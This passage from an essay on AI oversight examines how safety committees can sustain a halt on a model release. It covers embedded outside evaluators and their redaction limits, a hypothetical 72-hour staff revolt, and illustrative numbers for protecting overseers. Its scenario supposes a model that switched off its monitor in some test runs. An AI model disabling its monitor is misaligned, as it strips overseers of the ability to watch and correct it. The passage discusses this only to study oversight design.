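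The committee's legal duty would not settle a staff revolt either. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, so they can lawfully ignore a falling valuation. But if most researchers threatened to leave over a halt, a director could give in and sincerely argue, as OpenAI's executives did in 2023, that the company's collapse would defeat the mission. OpenAI also has not confirmed that the committee's contractual rights would survive a planned share listing.

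### Outside evaluators

A committee often can't publish the evidence for a halt, but an outside evaluator who has seen it can at least confirm that it exists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for deeper access.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in preset categories and decides what falls within them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, so Anthropic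 would risk public criticism if it hid an embarrassing result under a false label.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the visiting staff and may request redactions of non-public information.

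Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a committee that halts a release will usually be dealing with an unreleased model. The evaluators could send their full findings to the safety committee but could not tell the public that the committee's evidence was sound. Their findings would strengthen the committee's judgement but would not help much against a press campaign.

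Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from employee conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks a halt rests on a faulty test, or that the company has ignored a real danger, may therefore keep quiet or call a reporter. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

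A redacted report can still be useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a 2026 pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Limits on access can do more damage than redaction. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says the restrictions at OpenAI may prevent it from determining whether models can act against users.

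Evaluators work for other organisations, so a staff revolt or a falling share price at the company does not threaten their jobs. But the company still controls their access. If a pilot lasts six weeks, the company can avoid an awkward evaluator by not inviting them back.

### The first 72 hours of a halt

A hypothetical private company has 900 employees and a safety committee of five. On Monday at 9 am, the committee votes 3 to 2 to halt a release planned for Thursday, because the model switched off its monitor in 3 of 40 test runs. A sales executive who opposes the halt knows a reporter.

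| Hours after the vote | Without preparation | With preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–3 | Staff get one sentence about a delay "for safety reasons" | The chair briefs the main partner and the regulator, then gives staff the test result, the vote, the cost and the conditions for release |
| 3–12 | The executive leaks the $200 million cost and the split vote, and the committee declines to comment | The executive calls the same reporter, who already has both facts and asks about the test |
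| 12–24 | Two managers give conflicting explanations, and investors discuss replacing the committee | The chair answers questions, and managers confirm that launch bonuses are safe |
| 24–48 | 500 employees sign a letter demanding the release | 150 employees sign a letter asking for a faster retest, and an evaluator confirms the three failures |
| 48–72 | The committee publishes its reasons, one member changes sides, and the model ships without a fix | Engineers complete 100 of the 300 runs without a failure, and the halt continues |

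The right-hand column is optimistic because it assumes that the evaluator's terms allow a public comment and that most employees trust the chair. A founder who wanted the release and held most of the votes could replace the committee by Monday afternoon, however good its statement was.

Now suppose the test was faulty because a maintenance script had switched off the monitor in all three runs. At the prepared company, the engineers rerunning the test would probably find the script, and the committee could then correct the record and lift the halt. The unprepared company still ships the model by Thursday, which happens to be the right result. But nobody there has found the fault, so the company may use the same test on its next model, and staff will have learned that they can overrule the committee with a petition.

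### Protecting mistakes

Any structure that helps an overseer resist pressure also helps an overseer who is wrong. This objection is serious because a needless halt can deny patients a useful tool, and overseers shielded from pressure may stop listening. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research but also concentrates authority in a small group. The trustees even choose their own successors.

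Invented numbers can help compare the remedies. Suppose that 60 of 100 halts are justified and 40 are mistakes. Press campaigns overturn half of each kind if nothing protects the overseer, and a tenth of each if the overseer is well insulated. An expiry date ends a halt unless the committee renews it, and the committee renews 90% of the justified halts and half of the mistaken ones. An outside reviewer also upholds 90% of the justified halts, but only 20% of the mistaken ones.

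| Arrangement | Justified halts lost | Mistaken halts kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 30 | 20 |
| Insulation only | 6 | 36 |
| Insulation and an expiry date | 11 | 18 |
| Insulation and outside review | 11 | 7 |

Compared with no protection, insulation saves 24 justified halts and preserves 16 more mistaken ones. It is worth having if losing a justified halt does more than two-thirds as much harm as keeping a mistaken one. Adding outside review removes about 29 of the mistaken halts but loses about five more justified ones, which is worthwhile unless losing a justified halt is more than five times as harmful as keeping a mistaken one. It could be that harmful if the model might help someone cause a mass-casualty attack. In such cases, the reviewer could publish an opinion and leave the final decision to the committee.

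A review fails if the company picks the reviewer after the dispute starts or withholds the evidence, so the two sides should agree on a reviewer, a deadline and access rights beforehand. Setting an expiry date takes less work than a review and stops a halt from continuing out of habit. But the danger may outlast the expiry date, and opponents can time their campaign for the week of the renewal vote. Renewal should require a new written reason but only a simple majority, because a unanimity rule would let opponents block it by persuading one member.

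Publishing the file on a halt after a year would be too late to affect whether the halt survives, but it gives overseers a reason to be careful, since they know others will read it. Most security flaws described in the file should be fixed by then. OpenAI's agreement already requires the for-profit company to publish a report on its mission at least annually, and Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to disclose when and how the safety committee delayed releases. Companies will be tempted to publish summaries instead of the full files, as OpenAI did with the WilmerHale investigation.

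An overseer can also agree in advance on what will reopen a decision. New evidence should reopen it even if it comes from a leak, because an engineer who finds a falsified test may have nowhere else to take it. A petition or a week of hostile headlines should reopen it only if it contains something the committee did not know.
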